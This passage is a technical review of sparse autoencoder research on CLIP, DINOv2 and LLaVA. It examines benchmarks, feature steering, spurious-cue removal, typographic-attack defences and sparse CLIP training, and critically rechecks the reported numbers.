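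Standard benchmarks for language-model SAEs have similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) computed their scores at many points during training. Scores on two benchmarks that measure the effect of removing features got worse as training went on when the test removed 500 features. On several other measures, the best of four similar Matryoshka SAEs was different in each of three training runs. Small differences between vision dictionaries may be equally unreliable.

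### Larger dictionaries match better but often respond worse

The table shows which dictionary size gave the best match between feature groups and bird attributes, and how the groups' response to edited birds changed as the dictionary grew.

| Encoder | SAE type | Best match at | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | BatchTopK | 512 features | rises and falls with the matching score |
| CLIP | Matryoshka | 256 | rises and falls with the matching score |
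| CLIP | TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then drops sharply |
| CLIP | JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly stable |
| DINOv2 | BatchTopK | 512 | roughly stable |
| DINOv2 | Matryoshka | 256 | best at the largest sizes |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 2,048 | peaks at 256 to 512, then drops somewhat |
| DINOv2 | JumpReLU | 4,096 | peaks at 256 to 512, then drops somewhat |

On scenes, CLIP features matched object labels better as the number of features grew, levelling off at around 512 to 1,024. Beyond that, the response to removed objects got worse for BatchTopK and TopK, while for JumpReLU it got worse only at 4,096 features. Matryoshka kept improving up to 2,048 features but scored lower overall. With DINOv2, the decline was mild.

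Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes are the best compromise. Similarly, in TopK dictionaries with 1,024 features, 16 or 32 active features per image gave the best overall results, and matching got much worse above 32. The conclusion about size has exceptions, most notably Matryoshka dictionaries on DINOv2, so it is safer to treat it as a warning against judging a large dictionary by its matching score alone.

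"Moderate" also means something different here than for the open suites. The CLS token of CLIP ViT-L/14 has 1,024 numbers, so dictionaries of 256 or 512 features are smaller than the activation they describe. The largest has an expansion factor of 4, so the experiment doesn't cover dictionaries as large as CLIP-Scope's, where the factor is 64.

Overfitting probably explains part of the decline on birds, since CUB has only 5,994 photographs for training 4,096 features. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the reconstruction error on test images rose as the dictionary grew, and Klotz and colleagues also suspect overfitting. But on COCO the error kept falling while the response to edits got worse, so there must be another cause. A larger dictionary may contain more features like the tennis feature, which respond to an object's typical surroundings and so match its label but stay active when the object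 is removed.

The two tests also rank all the CLIP dictionaries differently on scenes. Dictionaries with better matching tended to respond better to edits on birds, but on scenes the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

Klotz and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each attribute on the original CLIP vectors, and these classifiers matched the labels far better than any of the four types of SAE. The encoder's output therefore contains much of the information about the attributes, but small groups of SAE features don't isolate it.

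### How far to trust the labels and the edits

The labels cover only the concepts that people chose to list. A feature for blurred backgrounds can't match any bird attribute, however clear its meaning. The matching score measures only whether each concept has matching features, so a dictionary could score well even if most of its features were meaningless. Wrong labels also lower the score. Among the top images for "striped breast", one bird visibly has stripes but lacks the label.

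Reducing activations to on or off treats a barely active feature like a strongly active one. If an edit lowers a feature from 5 to 0.1, the perturbation score does not reflect the drop. Klotz and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a feature which encodes different concepts at different strengths is not properly separated. They also tried a matching method that uses activation strength. It did about as well on scenes with small and medium dictionaries, but its scores on birds were near zero, and it responded less well to edits on both sets. However, they replaced only the selection step, so the groups it selected still had to pass tests that ignore strength.

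The edited pictures are also imperfect. Klotz and colleagues used an image classifier to flag suspicious pairs, then reviewed these by hand. They checked every pair they kept in synCOCO, but only the flagged 54% in synCUB. In a blind recheck of 150 flagged and 150 unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 21% of the flagged pairs and 11% of the unflagged ones. They take 11% as the remaining error rate among unflagged pairs. But the original review had removed only 8% of the flagged pairs (130 of roughly 1,650), so some bad pairs probably remain among those too.

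Klotz and colleagues also measured how often an edit switched on or off the feature groups for attributes that should have stayed the same. This happened in 21% of cases on birds and 12% on scenes. On birds, the rate was 18% for TopK and 24% for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They consider this low, but one in five is a lot for an edit that should change one thing. The generator may have altered other parts of the bird, or activations close to zero may switch on or off after tiny changes.

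Such instability can even raise the score on synCOCO. The original picture always contains the object, so if the object's group is on for the original, it can only stay on or switch off after the edit, and switching off counts as correct. Having the generator reproduce each picture without removing anything would show how much of the score comes from this instability.

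## Switching features off to change what CLIP predicts

Klotz and colleagues edited pictures and checked whether the matching features responded, but researchers can also edit the features and check whether CLIP's prediction changes. Stevens and colleagues did this by hand, on chosen patches of single pictures. Joseph and colleagues measured the effect of thousands of features one at a time, then switched off groups of features to correct known CLIP mistakes.

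### How many features can steer a prediction

Their measure, steerability, uses zero-shot classification with a vocabulary of 5,000 words in place of a short list of classes. For each picture i, CLIP gives every word v a probability $P_i(v)$. Joseph and colleagues then set one feature to a fixed strength across the whole picture, run the rest of the network and record the new probabilities $\tilde P_i(v)$. The steerability of feature f is

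$$S_f=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of test pictures and $\mathcal V$ the vocabulary. The paper's printed formula omits the sum over words, but the reasoning behind the measure requires it. Suppose no word has much probability at first, and the feature then spreads all of it evenly over n words. The score is n × (1/n)², or 1/n. A feature that sends everything to "dragon" scores 1, and one that divides it among four words scores 0.25. The threshold for a steerable feature is 0.10, so it has to concentrate the probability on fewer than about ten words.

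Joseph and colleagues tested 12,000 of the 49,152 features in an L1 dictionary for layer 11, the last layer in their numbering. They used a strength of 150 because larger values had no further effect. Of the 12,000 features, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold, and about 100 sent all the probability to a single word. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features are steerable.

A feature can fail this test and still have a clear meaning. One feature mostly raised the probabilities of "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", which belong together, but the vocabulary may have no single word for what they share. Other features may affect CLIP's output only in combination with others, or not at all. The score also doesn't account for what the words mean, so a feature that splits the probability between "carrot" and "organization" scores the same as one that splits it between two synonyms.

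At the last layer, a high score is weak evidence that CLIP normally relies on the feature. After layer 11, CLIP only rescales the CLS token and projects it linearly before comparing it with the words. At a strength of 150, the feature's direction probably outweighs everything else in the token, so the result depends mainly on which word vectors lie closest to that direction, and hardly on the picture.

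Joseph and colleagues also steered the encoder's own neurons. With a quarter of the neurons at layer 11 (192), they could reach about 50 of the 5,000 words (1%), and with a quarter of the features (more than 12,000), about 550 (11%). The features reached 11 times as many words with 64 times as many directions, so the average neuron reached more words than the average feature. The share of steerable neurons was also about the same as the share of steerable features. The features' larger reach is useful to anyone who wants to steer CLIP towards a particular word, but it may come from the size of the dictionary alone. Steering along 12,000 random directions would show how much the SAE's training adds.

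### Removing an unwanted cue

Two experiments by Joseph and colleagues concern spurious cues, properties that tend to occur with the right answer but aren't part of it. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify a bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the cue is the background. CLIP often gets waterbirds on land wrong. In CelebA, the task is to predict the gender label of a face, and the cue is blond hair. Other researchers usually predict hair colour with gender as the cue, as in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), so these CelebA results are not comparable with most others.

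The main measure is worst-group accuracy, which is CLIP's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Each combination of answer and cue forms a group, such as waterbirds on land. Overall accuracy can be high even when CLIP fails on a small group.

To find the features tied to a cue, Joseph and colleagues divide the training pictures into a set $D_A$ with the cue and a set $D_{\bar A}$ without it. They select every feature whose average activation is higher on the first set by more than a threshold τ:

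$$F=\Big\{\,j:\ \mathbb E_{x\sim D_A}[f_j(x)]>\mathbb E_{x\sim D_{\bar A}}[f_j(x)]+\tau\,\Big\}.$$

For example, suppose τ is 0.5. A feature that averages 0.8 on blond people and 0.1 on everyone else is selected, while a smile feature with averages of 0.40 and 0.35 is not. All the selected features are then set to zero at one layer, and CLIP classifies the picture.

This rule can select too many features. If most blond people in the training pictures are women, features for make-up or long hair will also be more active on the blond pictures, although they carry information about the label itself. The choice of τ therefore matters, so Joseph and colleagues tried values from 0.000001 to 1 on validation pictures. Under a strict criterion, they chose the threshold that was best for both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed criterion, they chose the one that helped the worst group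 most, as long as the other groups lost no more than 4%.

The table gives the worst-group accuracy at the best layer for each method.

| Task and rule | Unedited CLIP | SAE features off | Neurons off | Random features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.78% | 81.11% (layers 7 and 8) | 78.89% | 77.78% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.78% | 86.67% (layer 9) | 80.56% | 78.89% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.43% | 24.61% (layer 2) | 22.43% | 22.43% |
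| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.43% | 36.60% (layer 5) | 22.43% | 22.59% |

The strict gains are small. The CelebA accuracies for the worst group change in steps of 0.56 points, which fits a group of 180 pictures. If so, the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% means that CLIP classified six more pictures correctly, in the best of nearly 60 combinations of layer and dictionary. The Waterbirds numbers fit a group of 642 pictures, with 14 more classified correctly. The CelebA effect is probably still real, because the best dictionary improved the worst group at all 12 layers, while switching off random features changed almost nothing.

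Even under the relaxed rule, CLIP gets almost two thirds of the worst Waterbirds group wrong, which is worse than random guessing. Under the strict rule, the edit changed nothing at six of the 12 layers. The paper's main table also makes the Waterbirds result look better than it is, because it lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% beside a worst-group accuracy of 24.61%, and these come from different dictionaries. The dictionary that reached 71.95% overall lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%, and the one that reached 24.61% on the worst group raised overall accuracy only from 68.81% to 68.99%.

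The relaxed rule also gave higher overall accuracy on CelebA than the strict one (94.72% against 93.61%). The strict rule may have removed too few features.

Residual stream neurons are again a weak baseline. A stronger one would remove a single direction, the difference between the average activations with and without the cue, which needs no SAE. Other methods have produced larger gains on Waterbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) uses a statistical method to break the final vectors of a CLIP ViT-B/32 into 50 concepts and removes the background concepts, which improves worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* gains 13.5 points by giving the activations equal variance in every direction before training a linear classifier. These comparisons are rough because the starting points differ and the second method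 needs labels to train its classifier.

The best layers were earlier for Waterbirds than for CelebA under both rules. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds, which are spread over the picture, are easier to separate in early layers, before the network mixes them with other information. Blond hair occupies a smaller area and may be easier to separate in later layers. Two tasks are too few to test this explanation.

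### Misleading words in pictures

Because CLIP learned from pictures with captions, it also responds to words written in an image. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify the photograph as a tiger. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

Joseph and colleagues used the same selection rule to find features for written words. They copied pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, added a misleading word to each copy, and compared the average last-layer activations of the originals and the copies. To allow for feature splitting, they also added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one, a fairly strict limit given that two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. With τ = 1, the final set had 495 of the 49,152 features, or about 1%.

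They compared this with Defense-Prefix, a method by Azuma and Matsui that inserts a learned token before the class name in the text. Defense-Prefix changes only the input to the text encoder and the SAE edit changes only the image encoder, so users can combine them. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks of pictures with misleading words.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
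|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features off | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The abstract claims "state-of-the-art performance on defense against typographic attacks", but the SAE method alone leads only on PAINT, by one point, and Defense-Prefix is better on the other two benchmarks. Combining the two methods gives the best or tied-for-best result on all three benchmarks, but it beats both single methods only on the third. The results section makes a more limited claim, calling the SAE method competitive on the benchmarks where it trails.

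A later paper, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), finds the attention circuits in CLIP that carry written words and weakens or removes them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trains sparse dictionaries on single attention heads to find the heads that read text, then shifts their attention away from the image patches. It uses the sparse features only to locate these heads, and makes the edit in the heads themselves. It reports better results than earlier defences, with improvements of up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four benchmarks and a loss of at most 1% on ordinary pictures.

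Switching off the 495 features lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points. If the defence gains six points on attacked pictures, as on RTA-100, overall accuracy improves once about one picture in ten carries a misleading word. If it gains 25 points, as on the third benchmark, about one in 40 is enough. The loss is probably larger for some uses, because ImageNet rarely requires reading. For example, CLIP could lose much more accuracy when recognising shops by their signs.

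### Amplifying an image's own features

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), which strengthens features instead of removing them. VS2 amplifies whichever features the image already activates, so it needs no labels or list of unwanted features. It uses a TopK SAE trained on the final-layer CLS tokens of unlabelled images from the target dataset.

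VS2 decodes a token's sparse code twice, once unchanged and once with all activations multiplied by a factor γ above 1. The difference between the two outputs is the steering vector v. VS2 then adds λv to the original token, where λ sets the size of the step, and rescales the result to the token's original length. Because VS2 doesn't replace the token with the SAE's reconstruction, the token keeps the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

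The result has a simple closed form. Both decodings contain the same bias b, which cancels, so v is γ − 1 times the decoded features without b. Those decoded features equal x − b + ε, where ε is the reconstruction minus x. Therefore

$$x+\lambda v \;=\; x+\alpha\,(x-b)+\alpha\,\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha=\lambda(\gamma-1).$$

Since b is close to the average token, VS2 pushes each image away from the average image, with some error. The ratio of the error's length to the push's length is the square root of the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. If that share is a quarter, the error is half as long as the push.

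A small example shows why such a push can help. Suppose tokens have two coordinates, the average is (4, 0), and one image is at (5, 1). The first coordinate mostly reflects what all images have in common, so the image's direction is only 11° from the average. With α = 1, the push adds (1, 1) and moves the image to (6, 2), which is 18° from the average. CLIP compares directions, so what is distinctive about the image now counts for more.

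The table shows zero-shot accuracy with CLIP ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 (small pictures of 100 kinds of object), CUB (bird photographs) and Tiny ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 63.96% | 55.06% | 61.08% |
| SAE reconstruction in place of the token | 63.42% | 51.43% | 54.84% |
| VS2 | 68.08% | 56.14% | 62.92% |

With a separate SAE for each dataset, VS2's largest gain is 4.12 points, on CIFAR-100. On the smaller ViT-B/32, the gains on the three datasets were 0.93 to 3.45 points, and accuracy also improved on six other datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy improved most for classes that CLIP confuses with a similar class. For example, accuracy on tractors, which CLIP often misclassified as lawn mowers, rose from 55% to 80%. VS2 adds less than 0.1% to CLIP's computation. TPT, which adjusts the text prompt separately for every test image, takes about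 16 times as much computation as plain CLIP. TPT was slightly less accurate than VS2 on CIFAR-100 and CUB but much more accurate on Tiny ImageNet (62.77% against 58.14%).

The closed form also suggests that VS2 may not need an SAE. With a perfect SAE, the error term disappears, and the same push could be computed from the average token alone. The main comparison doesn't include that baseline. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that 13 SAEs of very different widths and sparsity all gave between 64.1% and 64.6% on CIFAR-100, as expected if the push away from the average produces most of the effect. But steering vectors from different SAEs sometimes had a cosine similarity as low as 0.14. Good SAEs with the same centre should produce much more similar vectors, so the formula may not fully explain the results.

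VS2 needs an SAE that suits the images. When Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on all three datasets, VS2 still improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CUB, accuracy fell by 2.95 points with ViT-B/32 and 5.84 with ViT-B/16, because the SAE reconstructed the bird images less accurately than using the average would have. On aircraft photographs, which the SAE was not trained on, accuracy fell from 24.87% to 18.57%.

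They therefore added a check that skips the steering when the SAE reconstructs an image badly. It prevented the loss on aircraft by switching VS2 off for nearly every picture. It worked less well on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, where plain CLIP scored 31.61% and unchecked steering 30.76%. The strictest version of the check still allowed steering on 54% of the pictures, and accuracy fell further, to 30.39%. So a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that steering will help.

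### Why good reconstruction need not help the task

An SAE learns to reproduce activations, so it favours whatever changes them most. In a bird photograph, that could be the foliage or the bird's pose, while identifying the species may depend on a thin ring around the eye. Chatzoudis and colleagues call this mismatch the gap between reconstruction and task saliency. VS2 amplifies all active features alike, including any for the foliage.

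A second version of the method, VS2++, is meant to estimate how much choosing features better could help. For each test picture, it uses DINOv2 to find the 50 most similar training pictures. It splits these into pictures that seem to share the test picture's class and the rest, then subtracts the second group's average features from the first group's. Decoding this difference gives the steering vector. Features common to both groups, such as foliage, largely cancel.

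VS2++ needs labels for the 50 neighbours, which can be CLIP's predictions or, as an upper limit, the true labels. The table gives the ViT-B/16 results for both, and for a version that uses the same groups but subtracts their average CLIP vectors without an SAE.

| Labels of the neighbours | Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's guesses | VS2++ | 79.14% | 57.02% | 76.92% |
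| | no SAE | 78.97% | 53.95% | 76.79% |
| True labels | VS2++ | 85.40% | 61.91% | 81.55% |
| | no SAE | 84.12% | 61.51% | 84.07% |

The 85.40% result is 21.44 points above plain CLIP, the largest gain for VS2++. But it relies on true labels, and the version without an SAE gains 20.16 points, so most of the improvement comes from the neighbours and their labels, with some help from DINOv2, which chooses the neighbours. The SAE helps most clearly on CUB with CLIP's guesses as labels, where the version without an SAE does worse than plain CLIP and VS2++ does about two points better.

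An SAE can reconstruct CLIP's activations less accurately and still work better for steering. Chatzoudis and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training loss that pulls the features of each training picture towards the average for its class, which requires class labels. On CIFAR-100, raising the weight of this term from 0.1 to 2 increased the unexplained variance from 34% to 57%, but also raised accuracy with steering from 68.8% to 70.8%. The gains on CUB and Tiny ImageNet were small, and on Tiny ImageNet with ViT-B/32, VS2 was slightly less accurate with this SAE than with the original.

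Steering test pictures with the average features of ten typical pictures from their true class gave 97.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This method uses the correct answer to choose the direction, so the result shows only that the features can separate the classes.

### Editing an image vector to match a text

Which features are useful can also depend on what the user is looking for. *TEVI* (Mahajan, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a text to decide which features of an image to keep, because a picture contains more than its caption describes. If a photograph of a person at a keyboard has the caption "a person working", the image vector also encodes details the caption leaves out, and these make the match with the caption worse.

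TEVI trains a TopK SAE on CLIP's final image vectors and adds a small network that turns the vector of a text into a mask m, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature. If z is the image's sparse code, the edited image vector is

$$W_{dec}^\top (z\odot m)+b ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. For the text "person", a good mask would keep the person features near full strength and lower those for the keyboard. The image encoder and the SAE stay fixed. The mask network learns with CLIP's matching loss, while the text encoder also continues to train. The training has to include masks from wrong captions as well as right ones. Without them, the share of pictures in the COCO collection for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first fell from 33% to 10%.

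Mahajan and colleagues first tested the idea on synthetic pictures of digits, which vary in properties such as colour and line thickness. They built an SAE with 26 features and fixed each direction to the text vector of one property, so they knew what every feature should mean. After they switched off the three features for line thickness, CLIP identified thickness about as often as by guessing, while the other properties were nearly unaffected. With an ordinary SAE and a learned mask, properties in the caption remained easy to identify (93.5% to 99.1%), but accuracy on colours that the caption left out fell from 100% to 22.6%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A mask applied directly to CLIP's vectors, without an SAE, had almost no such effect.

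On natural images, they used CLIP models they had trained on about 12 million image-text pairs. For 1,061 pictures whose captions name two objects, they edited the image vector once for each object and checked whether the result was closer to the right object. With the SAE, it was closer in 79.4% of cases, compared with 55.6% for the mask without an SAE and 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the SAE makes the edits more selective.

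However, the selectivity hardly improved search. The table gives the share of pictures for which the model ranks a correct caption first. DOCCI and IIW have long, detailed captions, and COCO and Flickr30k have short ones.

| Dataset | Plain CLIP | Text encoder trained further | Mask without SAE | TEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOCCI | 20.38% | 23.54% | 24.03% | 24.05% |
| IIW | 50.98% | 53.10% | 56.80% | 55.75% |
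| COCO | 32.98% | 35.60% | 35.79% | 35.52% |
| Flickr30k | 59.66% | 63.21% | 63.57% | 64.54% |

Extra training of the text encoder alone accounts for most of TEVI's gain on three of the four datasets, and the mask without an SAE does about as well as TEVI on all four. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that noisy captions and imperfect separation of concepts limit the SAE's benefit. Zero-shot classification stayed about the same overall, with small losses on three versions of ImageNet and a gain of 2.6 points on CIFAR-100.

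The edit also takes extra time, because each image needs a new vector for every text it is compared with. For search, Mahajan and colleagues therefore use plain CLIP to find the ten best candidates and TEVI only to reorder them. They have not yet extended the method to CLIP models trained on billions of pairs, which would probably need much larger and more varied SAEs.

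## Steering LLaVA through its image encoder

LLaVA receives images only through CLIP's image encoder, so editing CLIP's features can change what LLaVA writes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues added and removed objects in LLaVA's answers by changing one feature at a time.

### From patch tokens to words

The steered model, LLaVA-1.5, has three parts. A CLIP ViT-L/14 turns an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each. A small network, the adapter, converts each patch token into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, then takes these vectors together with the user's question and generates the answer.

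Pach and colleagues put an SAE after layer 22 of CLIP, between CLIP and the adapter. It is a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK and 65,536 features (an expansion factor of 64), trained on two random tokens from each ImageNet image. They leave CLIP, the adapter and Vicuna unchanged. Editing patch tokens this late would hardly affect CLIP's own predictions, which come from the CLS token, but LLaVA takes the patch tokens directly as input.

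To steer, they choose a feature k and set its activation to a fixed value α on every token of the picture. The other features keep their activations, and the decoder turns the result back into tokens. Since the decoder is linear, the new token is

$$\tilde v_i=\hat v_i+(\alpha-a_{ik})\,d_k,$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction of token i, $a_{ik}$ the feature's original activation there and $d_k$ its direction. So the edit moves every token along a single line. On a blank picture, where a pencil feature is presumably off everywhere, all tokens receive the same push, $\alpha d_k$.

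The formula starts from the reconstruction $\hat v_i$ instead of the original token, so LLaVA also loses whatever the SAE fails to capture. For CLS tokens at the same layer, a dictionary of this type and width explains 76.6% of the variance. Chatzoudis and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping the original token and adding only the change to it.

### Pencils in a love poem

In the best-known example, Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a white image and the instruction "Write me a short love poem". Without steering, the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they raised the activation of a pencil feature, the poem took on attributes of pencils until it mentioned nothing else. Features for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows had a similar effect when the instruction was to write the title of a scientific article.

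They could also make LLaVA leave objects out of its descriptions. One photograph showed a cutting board with knives and strawberries, and another showed a laptop beside a holder full of pencils. When they set the knife and laptop features to increasingly negative values, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and the laptop as a computer monitor, then stopped mentioning them. It still described the board, the strawberries and the pencil holder correctly.

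An SAE feature is zero when its concept is absent, and it is never negative on a real picture. Setting the "knife" feature to a negative value therefore goes beyond removing the concept and pushes the tokens away from "knife", into a region that CLIP may never produce by itself.

### The one-word test

To measure the effect across many features, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA, "What is shown on the image? Use exactly one word." They set one feature at a time to 100 and computed the cosine similarity, in CLIP's shared space, between LLaVA's word and the 16 images that most activate the feature.

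| Input | Features steered | Similarity without steering | Similarity with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| White image | first 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 random ImageNet pictures | first 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

CLIP similarities between a word and a picture cover a narrow range. For comparison, the average similarity is 0.283 between a picture and its correct ImageNet class name, and 0.185 between a picture and a random class name.

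The paper treats these two values as a lower and an upper bound and reports that steering gains about 22% of the range between them. But 22% is the relative increase in the score on the white image, from 0.212 to 0.259, and doesn't depend on the bounds. The range is 0.098 and the gain is 0.047, so steering covers about 48% of the range, more than twice the paper's figure. On the ImageNet pictures it covers 53%.

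The two bounds aren't strict limits, though, because they come from class names and typical pictures of a class, while the test uses LLaVA's own words and a feature's top images. The choice of features may matter more. With the Matryoshka cuts that Pach and colleagues normally use, the first 1,000 features would all fall in the innermost group of 4,096, which training pushes towards broad concepts. We can't tell from this test how well the 94% of the dictionary outside that group steers.

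An average also doesn't show how many features work. It would be the same if half of them moved the answer all the way to their concept and the rest did nothing, or if all of them moved it halfway. One-word answers can't show whether longer answers stay fluent, or whether LLaVA still answers other questions about the picture correctly.

The published version of the paper adds a comparison with a simpler steering vector, the difference in means between pictures with and without a concept. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, SAE steering succeeded in 42.4% of attempts to insert a concept, against 35.8% for the difference in means, and in 52.5% of attempts to suppress one, against 33.3%. An answer had to meet two criteria to count as a success. Answers also followed the prompt more often with the SAE (85.8% against 66.2%). The SAE therefore did better, but most of its insertions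 still failed. According to the same summary, a golden retriever feature can make LLaVA mention dogs in general, and some features detect a concept but have no visible effect on the answer.

### Features that detect and features that steer

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured how common such ineffective features are. They trained an SAE of the same type and width on the same layer, and scored each of its 65,536 features for interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, they used CLIP-Dissect, an existing tool that picks the best label for a feature from a list of 1,197 visual concepts and rates the match. For steerability, they set the feature to a fixed value on a white image, asked LLaVA for one word, and measured how close that word was in meaning to the feature's label.

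They then split the features at the average of each score:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most features are of little use for explanation or control, since only 18.8% score high, meaning above average, on both measures. But if the two scores are unrelated, splitting each near the middle puts only about a quarter of the features in the top group, however good the dictionary is.

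In the table, 49% of the features with high interpretability steer well, compared with 41% of those with low interpretability. A clear label is therefore a weak predictor of whether a feature can change LLaVA's answer. This casts doubt on Pach and colleagues' suggestion that the MonoSemanticity score can help to select features for steering, although they measured clarity differently.

The dictionary also lacks many concepts that a user might want. It has a feature for 96.3% of the 1,197 visual concepts, but for only 72.8% and 55.3% of the concepts in two larger lists related to ImageNet, the SAE's training set. These figures may be somewhat low, because each feature gets just one label, so near-synonyms compete for the same feature. Pach and colleagues propose suppressing features to filter out harmful content before it reaches the language model, but such a filter could only cover concepts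 that have a working feature.

Kulkarni and colleagues respond by deleting the features with the lowest combined scores and adding new units, each trained to match one concept from the user's list. They report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. Some of the gain probably comes from the deletion alone, since dropping the lowest scores raises the average.

Steering can also help to name features. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*) activate one feature of the image encoder on an empty picture and ask the language model to describe the picture. The description reflects the feature's effect on the model, while the images that activate the feature most show only what it occurs with. But this method can't name features that have a clear meaning but no effect on the output, which could be up to a fifth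 of the dictionary by Kulkarni and colleagues' count.

### Building the sparsity into CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) object to adding an SAE after training. They argue that the reconstructed activations are less accurate than the originals, and that an SAE tends to lose the connection between images and text. Most CLIP dictionaries cover only the image encoder. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on vectors from both encoders, most features fired only on images or only on texts.

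Qin and colleagues instead train CLIP so that its output is sparse from the start. In both encoders, the final projection produces a longer vector, with 55,296 numbers instead of 768 for a ViT-L/14, and a ReLU then sets the negative values to zero. The loss is still CLIP's usual matching loss, with no decoder, reconstruction error or sparsity penalty.

This produces sparse vectors because CLIP's loss pushes down the scores of mismatched pairs. In ordinary CLIP, positive and negative products can cancel, so the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) have a score of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 although both use both coordinates. Without negative numbers, a picture and an unrelated text score zero only if they share no active coordinate. Training therefore tends to assign unrelated concepts to separate coordinates, which requires many coordinates. In small trials with a ViT-B/32 and 15 million image-text pairs,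 the ReLU lowered accuracy at the original vector length, and accuracy rose as the vectors got longer.

The same reasoning explains why features should fire on both images and text. The score of a pair is a sum of products, one per coordinate, so a feature that fires only on images is always multiplied by zero and adds nothing to the score of any true pair. An SAE's reconstruction loss doesn't push features to fire on both, because it treats each vector separately.

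Two other ways of enforcing sparsity, an L1 penalty and TopK with K = 512, gave clearly lower accuracy. Qin and colleagues suspect that these methods cut the number of active features too early in training, while the ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually. They control sparsity by capping the scale factor in CLIP's loss. A lower cap leaves fewer features active, which they cannot fully explain. One possible reason is that a smaller scale factor forces the model to separate true and false pairs by a wider margin, most easily by bringing the similarity of false pairs closer to zero.

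They then trained two ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion pairs, with caps of 50 (Sparse) and 40 (Sparse+), and a dense model for comparison.

| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six ImageNet-type tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
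| Classifying objects within boxes | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Finding the right COCO picture for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the right COCO caption for a picture | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

The sparse models match the dense one on classification but score up to 5.7 points lower on retrieval. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things. For comparison, replacing the activations of a ViT-B/32 with the reconstructions of one of Joseph's dictionaries lowered its average accuracy by 0.9 points on the first set of tests and 1.6 on the second. The longer projection adds 14% to the parameters of the image encoder, and Qin and colleagues do not settle whether the gains come from the longer projection or the sparsity.

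Sparse+ has clearer features than two existing SAEs, as measured by Clarity, the average similarity between the images that activate a feature. With CLIP as the encoder used to measure similarity, Sparse+ scores 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with 0.519 for the SAE from Joseph's group and 0.521 for the one by Daujotas. Random ImageNet images score 0.485, so Sparse+ is about twice as far above that baseline as either SAE.

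The two SAEs are weak baselines, though. The one from Joseph's group has 916 active features per picture, compared with 344 for Sparse+, and a feature that fires on more pictures usually fires on a less uniform set of them. Qin and colleagues count more than 10,000 active features per picture for the other SAE, while Daujotas, who trained it, reported about 60. That suggests Qin and colleagues used a different version or gave it activations it wasn't trained on. Dictionaries with 20 or 32 active features, such as those of Pach and colleagues and CLIP-Scope, would have been a harder test.

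Qin and colleagues plot how often each feature fires on images rather than texts, and conclude that features that fire on both dominate. They give no percentage, so their result can't be compared exactly with earlier SAEs, whose features mostly fire on only one of the two. They also found that the pattern already appeared after 1% of training.

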